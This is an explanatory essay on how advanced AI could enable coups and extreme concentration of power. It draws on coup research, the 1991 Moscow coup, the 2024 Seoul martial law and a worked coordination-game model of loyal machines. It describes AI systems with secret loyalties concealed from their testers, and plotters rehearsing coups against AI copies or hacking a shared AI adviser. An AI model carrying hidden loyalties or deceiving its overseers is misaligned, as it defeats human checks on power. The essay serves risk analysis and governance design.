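# Concentrated power and advanced AI: what historians and scholars of political power have found

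## Why students of political power are being asked about AI

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters for everyone else without effective limits. Historians, sociologists and political scientists have long studied this in monarchies, armies, political parties and trading companies. Since about 2025, a few artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have studied it too. They worry that very capable AI could give the people who control it more economic, military and political power than any person or group has ever held, and that the usual checks would fail. Checks are the institutions and people able to stop, expose or punish a power holder, such as courts, legislatures, the press and officials who refuse orders.

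This worry is about who controls AI systems that obey people, while the better-known one is about AI systems that escape human control.

The argument for bringing in people who study political power has four steps:

1. Advanced AI may greatly raise the power of whoever controls it.
2. Making AI systems do what their controllers want does not settle who the controllers are.
3. Today's checks grew up in a world where anyone with a large plan needed many other people to cooperate.
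4. So judging the danger, and designing new checks, takes people who know how the old checks worked and how they failed.

The literature supporting steps 1 to 3 is still young. Step 4 is more of an inference, and few people have stated it explicitly.

### The argument and the people who make it

The fullest statement comes from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI systems that beat top human experts at the skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. A coup ordinarily means an illegal seizure of executive power by people inside the state, by force or the threat of it. The paper extends the term to seizures of power by the head of an AI company, as well as by a president or a general.

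Part of their case for step 1 is arithmetic. They take an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second, and estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computation as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³), day and night. That range is so wide that it is hardly a forecast, but even a million copies would be a lot of labour for one company. Organisations that rely on people have to recruit them, pay them and keep them willing to work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

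Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could help someone seize power whether or not this effort succeeds. If it succeeds, a company or a government could align its systems to one person instead of to the public good. If it fails and nobody notices, a would-be ruler might still stage a coup with systems that later turn on him. Only an obvious failure would reduce the danger much, because few plotters would stake their lives on systems they could see were unreliable.

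The argument becomes historical at step 3. "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," Davidson and colleagues write. Their examples of how this restrains people at the top are officials who refuse instructions they think wrong, employees who blow the whistle and soldiers who decline to join coups. 80,000 Hours applies the point to constitutions and laws, which it says were designed for "a world which runs on human labour". Rose Hadshar, one of the three Forethought researchers, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs lots of willing people, "and that puts a limit on how crazy your project can be".

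In 2026 Longview Philanthropy offered to fund work on this argument. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year across twelve areas. Longview calls step 3 "coalition substitution". People who wanted central power used to need employees, soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers, and if machines take over most of those jobs, society loses the protection of individuals who can object. The call lists legal analysis, institutional economics and political philosophy under foundational research. Its career funding is for academics in law, political science, economics and computer science, and for former military officers, intelligence staff and civil servants. Other fields could apply, but the call doesn't name history, although its description of coalition substitution begins with the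 word "historically".

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs propose historical case studies as one way to judge how likely and how severe each danger is.

This agreement deserves less weight than the number of documents suggests. Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and commented on drafts of the essay by Stead and Hobbs. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. The agreement is closer to one argument repeated several times than to several groups reaching the same conclusion independently. But Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, who were outside this circle, had already warned in *How AI Fails Us* in 2021 that the dominant vision of AI tended to concentrate power and decisions "in an engineering elite". One of that group, the political theorist Danielle Allen, has since described the institutions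 of representation as technologies in their own right, which a new technology can disrupt. In the interview, published as *Prof. Allen*, Allen says policymakers have paid too little attention to this.

The history of coups can help in judging the risks of military AI, because it shows that plotters can succeed without most of the army. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures that 80,000 Hours takes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Coups are coordination games, in which each officer's best choice is to do what he expects the others to do, so a tiny force can win if it looks likely to. If that is right, automating only part of an army might be enough to cause concern.

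### Where power comes from

Stead and Hobbs borrow the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. That definition leaves open where the ability comes from. The best-known answer is from Michael Mann, who distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political power in his four-volume history *The Sources of Social Power* (1986–2013).

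Ideological power rests on control over meaning, norms and ritual. In January 1077 Henry IV, the German king, stood as a penitent outside the castle of Canossa because Pope Gregory VII had excommunicated him and his nobles were withdrawing their support. Gregory had no army that could have forced him to come. Economic power rests on control over production and exchange. During the Panic of 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan had a large say in which New York trust companies got rescue money and which ones closed. Military power is organised lethal force. In 193 members of the Praetorian Guard used it to murder the emperor Pertinax, and the Guard then auctioned off his throne. Mann uses "political power" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a state's capacity to regulate life across a territory from a centre. Napoleon's prefects exercised it from 1800, each running a French department on orders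 from Paris.

Many theorists treat military power as part of political power. Mann separates them, and the Praetorians illustrate the difference, since they could make an emperor but could not govern an empire. Different people often hold Mann's four sources of power, which limits what any one of them can do. For example, a billionaire has no tanks, and a general may have no following. People constantly convert one kind of power into another, but they need the cooperation of others, who may refuse or demand a lot in return.

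Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that human labour is hard to buy in bulk because people have particular skills and object to some tasks, organisations stop working well beyond a certain size, and new workers take decades to grow up. AI labour would have none of these limits, though it would still depend on the supply of computing hardware. If so, money would buy the work of soldiers, officials and propagandists much faster than it does now, and different kinds of power would be less likely to stay with different people.

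Writers on AI have more or less rediscovered Mann's list. Stead and Hobbs sort the ways people might lose power into political, economic, military, and "epistemic and ideological" (epistemic means related to knowledge). 80,000 Hours lists three routes: seizures of institutions, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on. Economic power is already concentrated in parts of the AI industry. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia made 83% of the AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, by value, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. None of these companies commands an army or runs a country, so by Mann's scheme they are powerful firms but not concentrations of power in the full sense.

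### The two problems of dictators

If cooperation restrains rulers, the evidence should be clearest where formal limits are weakest. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied such places in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), which Davidson and colleagues cite for their claim about dictators.

Svolik argues that every dictator faces two problems. The first is sharing power with allies, such as generals, party bosses and security chiefs, any of whom may turn on him. No court can enforce the bargains between them, so if he cheats his allies, their last resort is to threaten to overthrow him. The second problem is controlling the large majority of people who are shut out of power. A dictator who uses soldiers to suppress that majority makes the first problem worse, because he comes to depend on those soldiers, who can then ask for a larger share of power or take all of it.

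Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, in coups. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

The count covers only dictatorships and leaves out dictators who died of natural causes or left under their own regime's rules, so it doesn't measure how likely a dictator is to fall. It does show which kind of cooperation mattered most when dictators fell, and that makes the AI case more worrying. Stead and Hobbs list several ways a regime might entrench itself with AI, and two of them closely match Svolik's problems. Under "unitary leadership", a ruler uses loyal AI systems to carry out his will directly and no longer needs a ruling coalition. Under "human redundancy", ordinary people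 lose the leverage they had as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. (The "intelligence curse" is a version of this idea in which income from AI frees rulers and firms from needing people.) A dictator with both would have solved the problems of controlling his allies and the public, without arming anyone who could later bargain with him.

Whether such a thing is possible depends on what the machines can do and whom they obey.

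### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues name three features of advanced AI that would make it easier to seize power, even in democracies where coups are very rare. All three depend on systems much more capable than those of April 2025, when their report came out.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group above the law and everyone else. It can arise without a plot. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Leaders have their own reasons to press for loyal systems, and their legitimate authority makes the correct behaviour hard to write down. For example, it is hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when two branches of government disagree about what is legal. Human officials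 face the same problem, but thousands of them decide separately, while many copies of one system might all decide the same way.

Secret loyalty is a singular loyalty hidden from those who own, test or use the system. Davidson and colleagues compare a system with such a loyalty to a spy who seems to serve an institution while working for someone else. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, but they also mention officials and foreign states. By 2025, researchers had shown that they could train a model to conceal its aims, though those deceptions were basic and easy to find. Detection methods will also improve, but outside auditors may not get enough access, and their AI tools may not be good enough to examine a system much stronger than their own.

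Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI much more capable than anyone else's. One organisation could gain it as costs rise, as governments merge rival efforts into one project, or as the first company to automate its own research pulls ahead. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A four-month lead would then be very large. Executives could also gain exclusive access within an organisation by restricting the strongest systems on security grounds and keeping the unrestricted versions for themselves. The report also lists forces that work against exclusive access: more groups have been training models near the frontier, imitators have caught up cheaply, thieves may copy models, and profits attract new firms.

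Singular and secret loyalties become most dangerous once armies and governments depend on the AI systems that have them. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, since even a plotter with no robots could use an AI adviser that outthinks every rival. The three can also reinforce one another. For example, an executive with sole use of the best research systems would find it easier to build a secret loyalty into the next ones.

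### Objections

Many people who take AI seriously doubt that it will sweep institutions aside. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan chart views of AI by how seriously they take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. In one corner are technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They say this group includes many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both axes. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of the effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan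 and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argued for an earlier form of this view and put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

If institutions adopt AI slowly, a president could not replace the civil service with obedient software in a year or two, and courts, legislatures and voters would have time to react. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast pressed Hadshar on a version of this argument, pointing out how slowly armies buy new equipment. Hadshar agreed that they often do, but the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war, and an army that has always moved slowly may not be used to vetting equipment carefully when it suddenly has to hurry. Several of the dangerous scenarios also don't require rapid change. A head of state could fill the army and the ministries with personally loyal AI systems bought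 from competing companies over many years. Hadshar did concede that if change came at business-as-usual speed, human institutions would probably respond in time.

The disagreement is partly about pace, which nobody can settle from history. The second issue, which the word "bottleneck" tends to hide, is that many bottlenecks are people, such as procurement officers who want another test, regulators, and members of professional bodies and unions. Their slowness protects everyone else for as long as they keep their posts and their authority. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat institutions as safe either, calling them a source of stability that needs "serious reforms". Anyone planning those reforms would want to know which slow procedures were useful in the past.

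Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a more radical criticism in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They regard large AI models as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people. On that view, AI cannot provide a "truly post-human bureaucracy", because people still have to supply the knowledge, interpret the rules and live with the results. This would seriously weaken step 3 if a ruler had to do without people altogether, but he may not have to. The coups in Dahomey and Ghana suggest that reducing the number of necessary accomplices from thousands to dozens would already change the odds.

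Another objection is that even highly concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about extreme AI risks in general: "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway." Showing that people have permanently lost their influence requires showing that they have no realistic way to regain it. Stead and Hobbs's definition also has separate steps. AI must let a small group acquire power, the group must use it to disempower a majority, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Figures about chip manufacturing are relevant to the first step but hardly at all to the third.

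80,000 Hours also lists reasons why a concentrated future might turn out tolerable. AI could make everyone rich. A ruler who felt perfectly secure would have less reason to torture dissidents, and the ruler might be decent. A single AI developer would have no rivals to race against, and might be able to keep dangerous biology from people who would misuse it. 80,000 Hours does not find these reasons compelling. It argues that people willing to seize power are unlikely to be the kindest available, that a scramble for total control would make everyone more reckless, and that there are other ways to manage weapons and races. It also cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 while nobody could stop them.

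There is strong historical evidence that unchecked rule is bad, but little that it could be permanent, since no regime ever has been. Hadshar is also sceptical of "forever" claims, and thinks that ten or a hundred years of such a regime would be reason enough to prevent it. That seems the sounder argument, and it means the case for studying concentrated power does not depend on proving that it would last forever.

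Writers can also choose historical examples to suit their argument, citing Caligula to show that power corrupts or George Washington to show that institutions hold. Political scientists call a technical form of this mistake selection on the dependent variable, which means inferring the cause of an outcome by looking only at cases where it occurred. Barbara Geddes gave the standard demonstration in 1990. Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing economies such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore repressed labour unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at developing countries more generally, the connection largely disappeared.

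Picking failures as well as successes is a partial remedy. It means studying a coup that collapsed alongside an elected leader who did remove the checks on his power, and a secret police that could not save its state alongside a government that curbed its own secret police. A handful of cases still cannot show how often anything happens, which requires counts like Svolik's. But a single case can show in detail how a check worked, including who refused, what they risked and what they knew at the time. It can also refute a general claim, as the coup by ten soldiers in Ghana disproves the idea that every coup needs a large army.

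The last objection is the most serious, because the people making the argument partly accept it. If AI is as new as they say, patterns from a world of human soldiers and clerks may no longer hold. The political scientist Ian Bremmer has raised this possibility about his own "J-curve", which plots the stability of states against their openness. On the curve, closed states are fairly stable, they become fragile as they open up, and fully open states are the most stable. In the Nepali Times' *Can democracy survive AI*, Bremmer suggests that AI may now make closed systems more stable than open ones.

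To understand why a pattern might break, however, one has to know what produced it. Hadshar notes that Allied armies conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a long and visible competition with countries that ran things differently. Rivals mattered in both cases. A future regime might have no rivals, but these cases show that their loss is something to watch for, and suggest that keeping several strong powers in existence is worth some sacrifice. Scholars also know something about how old limits give way, because they have studied earlier changes. Farming made it possible to accumulate wealth and pass it on, and more hierarchical societies followed. Printing helped move influence from the church to city merchants.

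Scholars of political power cannot judge how capable AI systems will become or how dependably they will obey. Those questions are for engineers, who seldom know why military officers disobey orders. Step 4 is most persuasive as a claim about this division of labour.

### Four questions for every case

Historical cases are useful here only if someone asks the right questions about them, and the same questions about each one, so that a trading company in Bengal can be compared with an AI company in California.

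1. What limited power? The answer should name particular people or institutions, since "democracy" or "public opinion" is too vague to test against a machine.
2. Did that limit depend on the cooperation of many people? Some limits did not. Distance, cost, scarce materials and rival states have all restrained rulers whose own followers were perfectly obedient.
3. Would AI remove it? Here the three risk factors come in, along with the doubts about pace. A limit might also survive, or grow stronger, if courts, journalists and legislators get good AI systems of their own.
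4. What follows for AI governance? If a check worked because individuals could refuse, the task is to keep some people in positions where their refusal counts, or to build systems that refuse unlawful orders. If it worked because a rival existed, the task is to keep rivals in being.

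## The failed Moscow coup of August 1991 and why soldiers refuse

In August 1991 the Soviet Union's defence minister, interior minister and secret police chief tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Together they commanded nearly every armed man in the country, but they gave up on the third day.

### Three days in Moscow

Eight men ran the plot, calling themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency. Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB, the secret police, led them. Defence minister Dmitry Yazov brought in the army, and Vice President Gennady Yanayev provided a legal excuse because he could claim that Gorbachev was ill and that he was standing in for him. They wanted to act before 20 August, when Gorbachev planned to sign a treaty moving much of the central government's power to the republics. Yazov thought the treaty would break up the country, according to *The Russian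 Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study from the American military's Institute for National Strategic Studies.

On 18 August the plotters cut the telephone lines to Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and demanded that he declare a state of emergency or resign. He refused, and they kept him there under guard. The next morning state radio and television announced that Yanayev was in charge, and two divisions sent tanks into Moscow. Yazov had already given the high command its tasks at a meeting, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies found no evidence that any general there refused.

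The plotters failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic two months earlier. KGB commandos surrounded his country house but let him leave, for reasons that are still unclear. By nine he was in the White House, the Russian parliament building. Later he climbed onto a tank outside and urged people to defy the coup. State television showed this on the evening news. Viewers had also seen Yanayev's hands shake at a press conference where reporters openly accused him of staging a coup.

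Pavel Felgenhauer, a military correspondent who was at the White House, wrote in The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* that the defenders had a little over a hundred guns, most of them useless against armour, but that the tanks outside had no ammunition. A major with orders to guard a nearby bridge agreed to move six of these tanks up to the building, and officers inside then phoned friends in the army to say that part of the Taman division had changed sides. That night paratroopers under General Alexander Lebed arrived with orders to "secure" the building. One of the defence staff told the crowd to stop them with friendly embraces, and young people with flags sat on the hatches of the armoured vehicles so that nobody inside could get out and attack. The paratroopers left the next morning without explanation.

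On 20 August Yazov's deputy, Vladislav Achalov, met the commanders who were to storm the White House, and again nobody refused. Pavel Grachev, head of the airborne forces, later said he had doubted the plan but had not spoken up. Meanwhile he and the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were privately promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack. Officers from the KGB's assault units mingled with the crowd, and their commanders then warned a superior that the attack would end in bloodshed.

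At about one in the morning on 21 August, three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles near the White House. That night Achalov reported to Yazov on the size of the crowd, and Yazov ordered the troops to halt. In the morning he told Kryuchkov that he was "withdrawing from these games". The troops went back to barracks, and a day later Yazov, Kryuchkov and Yanayev were under arrest.

Accounts differ on whether the army actually refused. Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, writes that key units disobeyed orders and sided with the democrats. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* reported a version in which Shaposhnikov and Grachev flatly refused to order an assault. The Institute for National Strategic Studies is more sceptical, writing that only a few troops changed sides, that Yazov never gave the order to advance, and that many officers later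 changed their stories to look better. Shaposhnikov became defence minister within days, with Grachev as his chief deputy. The sceptical version seems closer to the truth, because so many commanders avoided committing to either side. General Viktor Samsonov in Leningrad, for example, announced the state of emergency on television, but by the early hours of 21 August, with the coup failing, he was neutral.

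Bad planning also mattered. Felgenhauer points out that China sent more than 100,000 troops into Beijing in 1989, while the Soviet army got fewer than 10,000 into Moscow, a larger city. General Mikhail Kolesnikov, whose superior had asked him to help impose martial law, looked at what was available and told the staff, "Guys, I'm going home to have a nap."

### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this kind of waiting decides most coups. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, whereas earlier scholars had treated it as a small battle, which the stronger or quicker side wins, or as a sort of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Officers on both sides belong to the same army and don't want to shoot each other, and anyone who picks the losing side may go to prison or worse. So they try to work out who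 will win, and the side that first convinces them it will win usually does.

This explains why plotters try to seize the radio station. Singh adds that they do better to announce that they have already won and that the army is with them than to talk about the government's crimes. Tom Davidson of Forethought described another method from Singh's book in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotter calls the senior commanders together, announces that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and waits. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as consent.

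Singh collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. Roughly two thirds of the attempts by top commanders succeeded, compared with about two fifths of those by middle-ranking officers and under a third of those from the lowest ranks. Singh attributes this to a general's ability to call meetings, use his connections and control what other officers hear. Coups also succeeded more often in countries where earlier coups had succeeded.

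Singh also drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, where most of the officers he met told him their politics had little to do with the side they chose. They thought about their own safety and their responsibility for their soldiers. The eighth case is Moscow, where he thinks the plotters had far more force but lost the contest over what officers believed. Yeltsin's people exaggerated the defections, and the plotters were inclined to believe these claims because they could not be sure their own troops would obey.

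### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Take a commander whose unit is about to meet one other unit. He gets:

- 3 if the side he prefers wins with him on it
- 1 if the other side wins with him on it
- −5 if the two units pick different sides and fight

Let p be the chance that the other unit joins the coup.

If he prefers the coup, joining is worth 3p − 5(1 − p) and staying loyal is worth −5p + 1(1 − p). Joining is better when 8p − 5 > 1 − 6p, which means p > 3/7, or about 43%.

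If he prefers the government, joining is worth 1p − 5(1 − p) and staying loyal is worth −5p + 3(1 − p). Joining is better when 6p − 5 > 3 − 8p, which means p > 4/7, or about 57%.

A commander's politics therefore determine his choice only when p is between 43% and 57%. Below that range even a supporter of the coup stays loyal, and above it even an opponent joins. An army made up entirely of government supporters would carry out a coup if each commander put p at 60%, while an army of coup supporters would stay loyal if each put it at 40%.

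The payoffs are invented, but preferences matter less the worse a fight would be. If a fight lowers payoffs by 20 instead of 5, the range in which preferences matter shrinks to 48–52%.

### Doubts about Singh, and a rival explanation

Reviewers have found Singh's case studies more convincing than his statistics. In *Seizing Power*, a review with the same title as the book, Sutton (2016) notes that the statistics rest on just two correlations, with rank and with past outcomes. Generals may win because they command more firepower, as the battle theory would predict. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz doubts that a country's past failures tell officers much about a new plot with a respected leader. She also thinks the 1967 case in Ghana counts against Singh, because loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters even though the plotters controlled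 the messages and senior officers were holding back.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects to Singh's choice of cases. Singh's sample starts in 1950, so it is heavy on Africa and Latin America and leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. Orbach has studied some of those coups and doubts that ideology matters as little as Singh believes. In February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win, until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the revolt. Even if the order worked by changing what everyone expected, as Singh could argue, it did so because Japanese officers regarded the emperor as divine. The same order from a prime minister would have changed expectations much less.

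Orbach also mentions Turkey in 2016, where the plotters seized a major television station and announced their victory, much as Singh would have advised. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh thinks street protests are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding. That claim looks too strong after Turkey, and in Moscow the size of the crowd made Yazov stop.

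John Lepingwell's *Soviet Civil-Military Relations and the August Coup* (1992) explains 1991 differently, by comparing two theories of why the Soviet army had obeyed civilians. In one, the Communist Party controlled the army from inside. In the other, officers were professionals with their own sphere of work who mostly stayed out of politics. Lepingwell found that the professional theory fitted better. Threats to the army's independence and the country's unity, along with the regime's falling legitimacy, drew officers into the coup. Their professionalism then left them unable to act, presumably because few of them thought an army should shoot civilians in its own capital.

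If Yanayev's hands had been steady and the plotters had cut the telephones and jailed Yeltsin, Singh would expect the generals to have gone along, while on Lepingwell's account many would still have balked. October 1993 provides some evidence for Singh, since troops loyal to Yeltsin stormed the same White House, then the seat of parliament, with a plan much like the one from 1991. But this time the order came from an elected president, so legitimacy could also explain why they obeyed. Both explanations are probably partly right. Professional scruples gave each general a reason to doubt that the others would act, and once enough of them had doubts, nobody wanted to act first.

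### How often coups succeed, and with how few soldiers

Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled one of the most widely used lists of coups. They count attempts by any elite inside the state apparatus, military or civilian, and call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Later updates raise the totals to 491 attempts and 245 successes, which is still about half.

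Under the seven-day rule, one of Forethought's examples is a failed coup. To show that a few soldiers can be enough, Davidson and colleagues write that 150 of them "successfully overthrew" President Léon M'ba of Gabon in 1963. The coup actually took place in February 1964. The soldiers arrested M'ba with few casualties, but French troops put him back in office within about two days.

The coups in Dahomey and Ghana are enough to support Forethought's point. In Gabon, the check that worked was the French army, which intervened for M'ba and didn't need any Gabonese soldier to refuse an order. Loyal machines would not remove that check. But it protects small countries with powerful allies, and no foreign army could do the same for the United States or China.

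Rulers have long protected themselves by counterbalancing, or dividing armed force among rival bodies so that none can seize power alone. A presidential guard or a militarised police force can play this role. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin tested how well counterbalancing works, using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had divided their forces. But regular officers resent a new rival force, and creating one can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Counterbalancing also made coups more likely to turn into civil wars, because it gives some armed men a reason to keep fighting.

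### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. His martial law commander then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Political scientists call this a self-coup, in which a leader in office uses force to remove the checks on his power. Yoon had a big advantage over the Moscow committee because he was the lawful head of the armed forces.

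Special forces flew to the Assembly by helicopter but arrived late because Colonel Kim Moon-sang, at the command that defends the capital, delayed their permission to enter restricted airspace. Staff barricaded the doors while members climbed over fences to get in. General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not done so. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and by half past four Yoon had given in. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025 and attributed the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

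Hardly anyone mutinied. Officers stalled, and as in Moscow, this was enough to stop the plan because it depended on speed. Every officer also learned from the vote what the law required, and knew that the others had learned it too.

### What loyal machines would change

Suppose some of the units in the worked example are machines that obey the plotter and always join. Davidson and colleagues warn about this singular loyalty. If m is the share of such machines and q is the chance that a unit led by a human joins, the chance that the other unit joins is m + (1 − m)q. The payoffs stay the same, so a commander still joins when this chance passes 3/7 or 4/7. The table gives the value of q at which it reaches each threshold.

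| Share of units that are the plotter's machines | Commander who prefers the coup joins if q is above | Commander who prefers the government joins if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 57% |
| 20% | 29% | 46% |
| 40% | 5% | 29% |
| 60% | joins whatever q is | joins whatever q is |

Once machines make up more than 4/7 of the force, a commander who wants to save the government joins the coup even if he is certain every other human will stay loyal. Well before that point, a rumour or two might persuade him to join.

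This assumes that commanders know the machines exist and whom they obey. If the loyalty were secret, it would not affect anyone's expectations until the machines moved.

Davidson told the AXRP podcast that the loyalty of 10% of the machines would be enough for a plotter if the other 90% "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis.

Machines would also reduce the uncertainty that protects governments now. Someone who asks a colonel to join a coup risks arrest, and a colonel who agrees may still change his mind on the night. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup would be much less risky for anyone who could reliably assess which AI systems would support it. With a copy of the system, a plotter could rehearse the coup in simulation thousands of times and adjust his orders until the system obeyed.

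Another of their scenarios requires no robots. Most of an army's officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it to tell all its users at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio broadcast, except that each officer would hear the news in private from a source he trusts.

Robots might also make fighting less terrible for the people who order it. Officers in Ghana held back partly because they did not want to waste their soldiers' lives. If a commander is risking only machines, he might count a fight as a loss of 1 instead of 5, and then his preferences decide which side he takes whenever he puts the coup's chances between 33% and 67%. It would be harder to rush officers into joining a coup they disliked, but they would also be readier to fight over it, and the civil wars that De Bruin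 links to counterbalancing could become more common.

### Engineers, suppliers and operators

One reply is that machines need people too. Someone has to decide whose orders the robots accept and write that into the software. Others have to load the weapons, keep the communications running and deliver spare parts. Any of these people could refuse, as a soldier can.

How much protection this gives depends on timing. A supplier who stops sending batteries makes no difference to a coup that is over by morning, but people who control something the plotter needs that night can make a big difference, as Colonel Kim did with his airspace. Unfortunately, jobs like Kim's look like paperwork, and an army might automate them long before it replaces its infantry.

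Engineers have more influence before a coup. Someone has to build an army's machines to obey one man, and among hundreds of engineers there is a fair chance that one will reveal the plan. This is a real obstacle for now, but Davidson and colleagues think it will disappear if AI systems take over designing other AI systems.

After a coup, the new ruler has to run the country. Davidson told the AXRP podcast about a military regime in Ghana that handed over power because so much of society would not cooperate with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused. But replacing the staff of every port, hospital and power station is a far bigger job than replacing a few battalions.

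The claim that loyal machines remove the need for support is plausible for the night of the coup, if enough of the machines are armed and deployed. It is much weaker for the preparations and for the years afterwards. Even so, a population that could bring down the new ruler might not do it, because people would again be in a coordination game, and this time each person would expect the others to obey the ruler.

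### Dividing control of military AI

Davidson and colleagues want no single person to control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. This is counterbalancing applied to software, and De Bruin's findings suggest doing it early, because a general who is about to lose sole command of a robot army has more to resent than one who never had it. It is hard to say how much military AI would be enough for a coup. Sixty soldiers were enough in Dahomey because the rest of the army stood aside, so even a small automated unit could be dangerous if the other forces stay passive.

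Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty or security flaw does not affect the whole force. But they note that the suppliers might all use the same company's AI to design their products, in which case a single flaw or hidden loyalty could still reach all of them. An army would therefore have to ask its contractors who owns them and which AI models they used.

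### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

The most ambitious remedy is to build military AI that refuses unlawful orders. This would give the machines something like the professionalism Lepingwell describes. In the example above, if 60% of the units were machines certain to resist an illegal seizure of power, the chance that the other unit joined could never exceed 40%, so no commander would join the coup.

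Military AI that refuses illegal orders would be a big change from present practice, in which AI systems follow instructions and human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. Davidson and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to trust a machine that can contradict a general about the law. A system that refused lawful orders in the middle of a war would also be a disaster.

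The law can also be unclear during a coup. On 19 August 1991, a robot soldier in the Soviet army would have received its orders from the lawful defence minister through the normal chain of command. The vice president was entitled to take over if the president could not do his job, and state media reported that Gorbachev was ill. Yeltsin rightly called this a coup, but he also took command of Soviet forces on Russian territory, even though those forces belonged to the Soviet government. The robot would have needed evidence that Gorbachev was healthy and under guard in Crimea, but the plotters had cut his telephone lines. AI systems may be easier to fool than people because they usually have less information about their situation. A plotter could also use a good AI adviser to search for a legal loophole that human officers would reject but an AI system might accept.

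Seoul was an easier case. The constitution let Yoon declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, and experts could have disagreed about whether this was one. But it also required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demanded it, so he had no right to stop the Assembly from meeting. A machine with the narrow rule "never prevent the legislature from meeting" would have had no difficult decision to make. A short list of such rules would miss some coups, and plotters would look for ways around it, but it is probably more reliable than a general instruction to obey the law.

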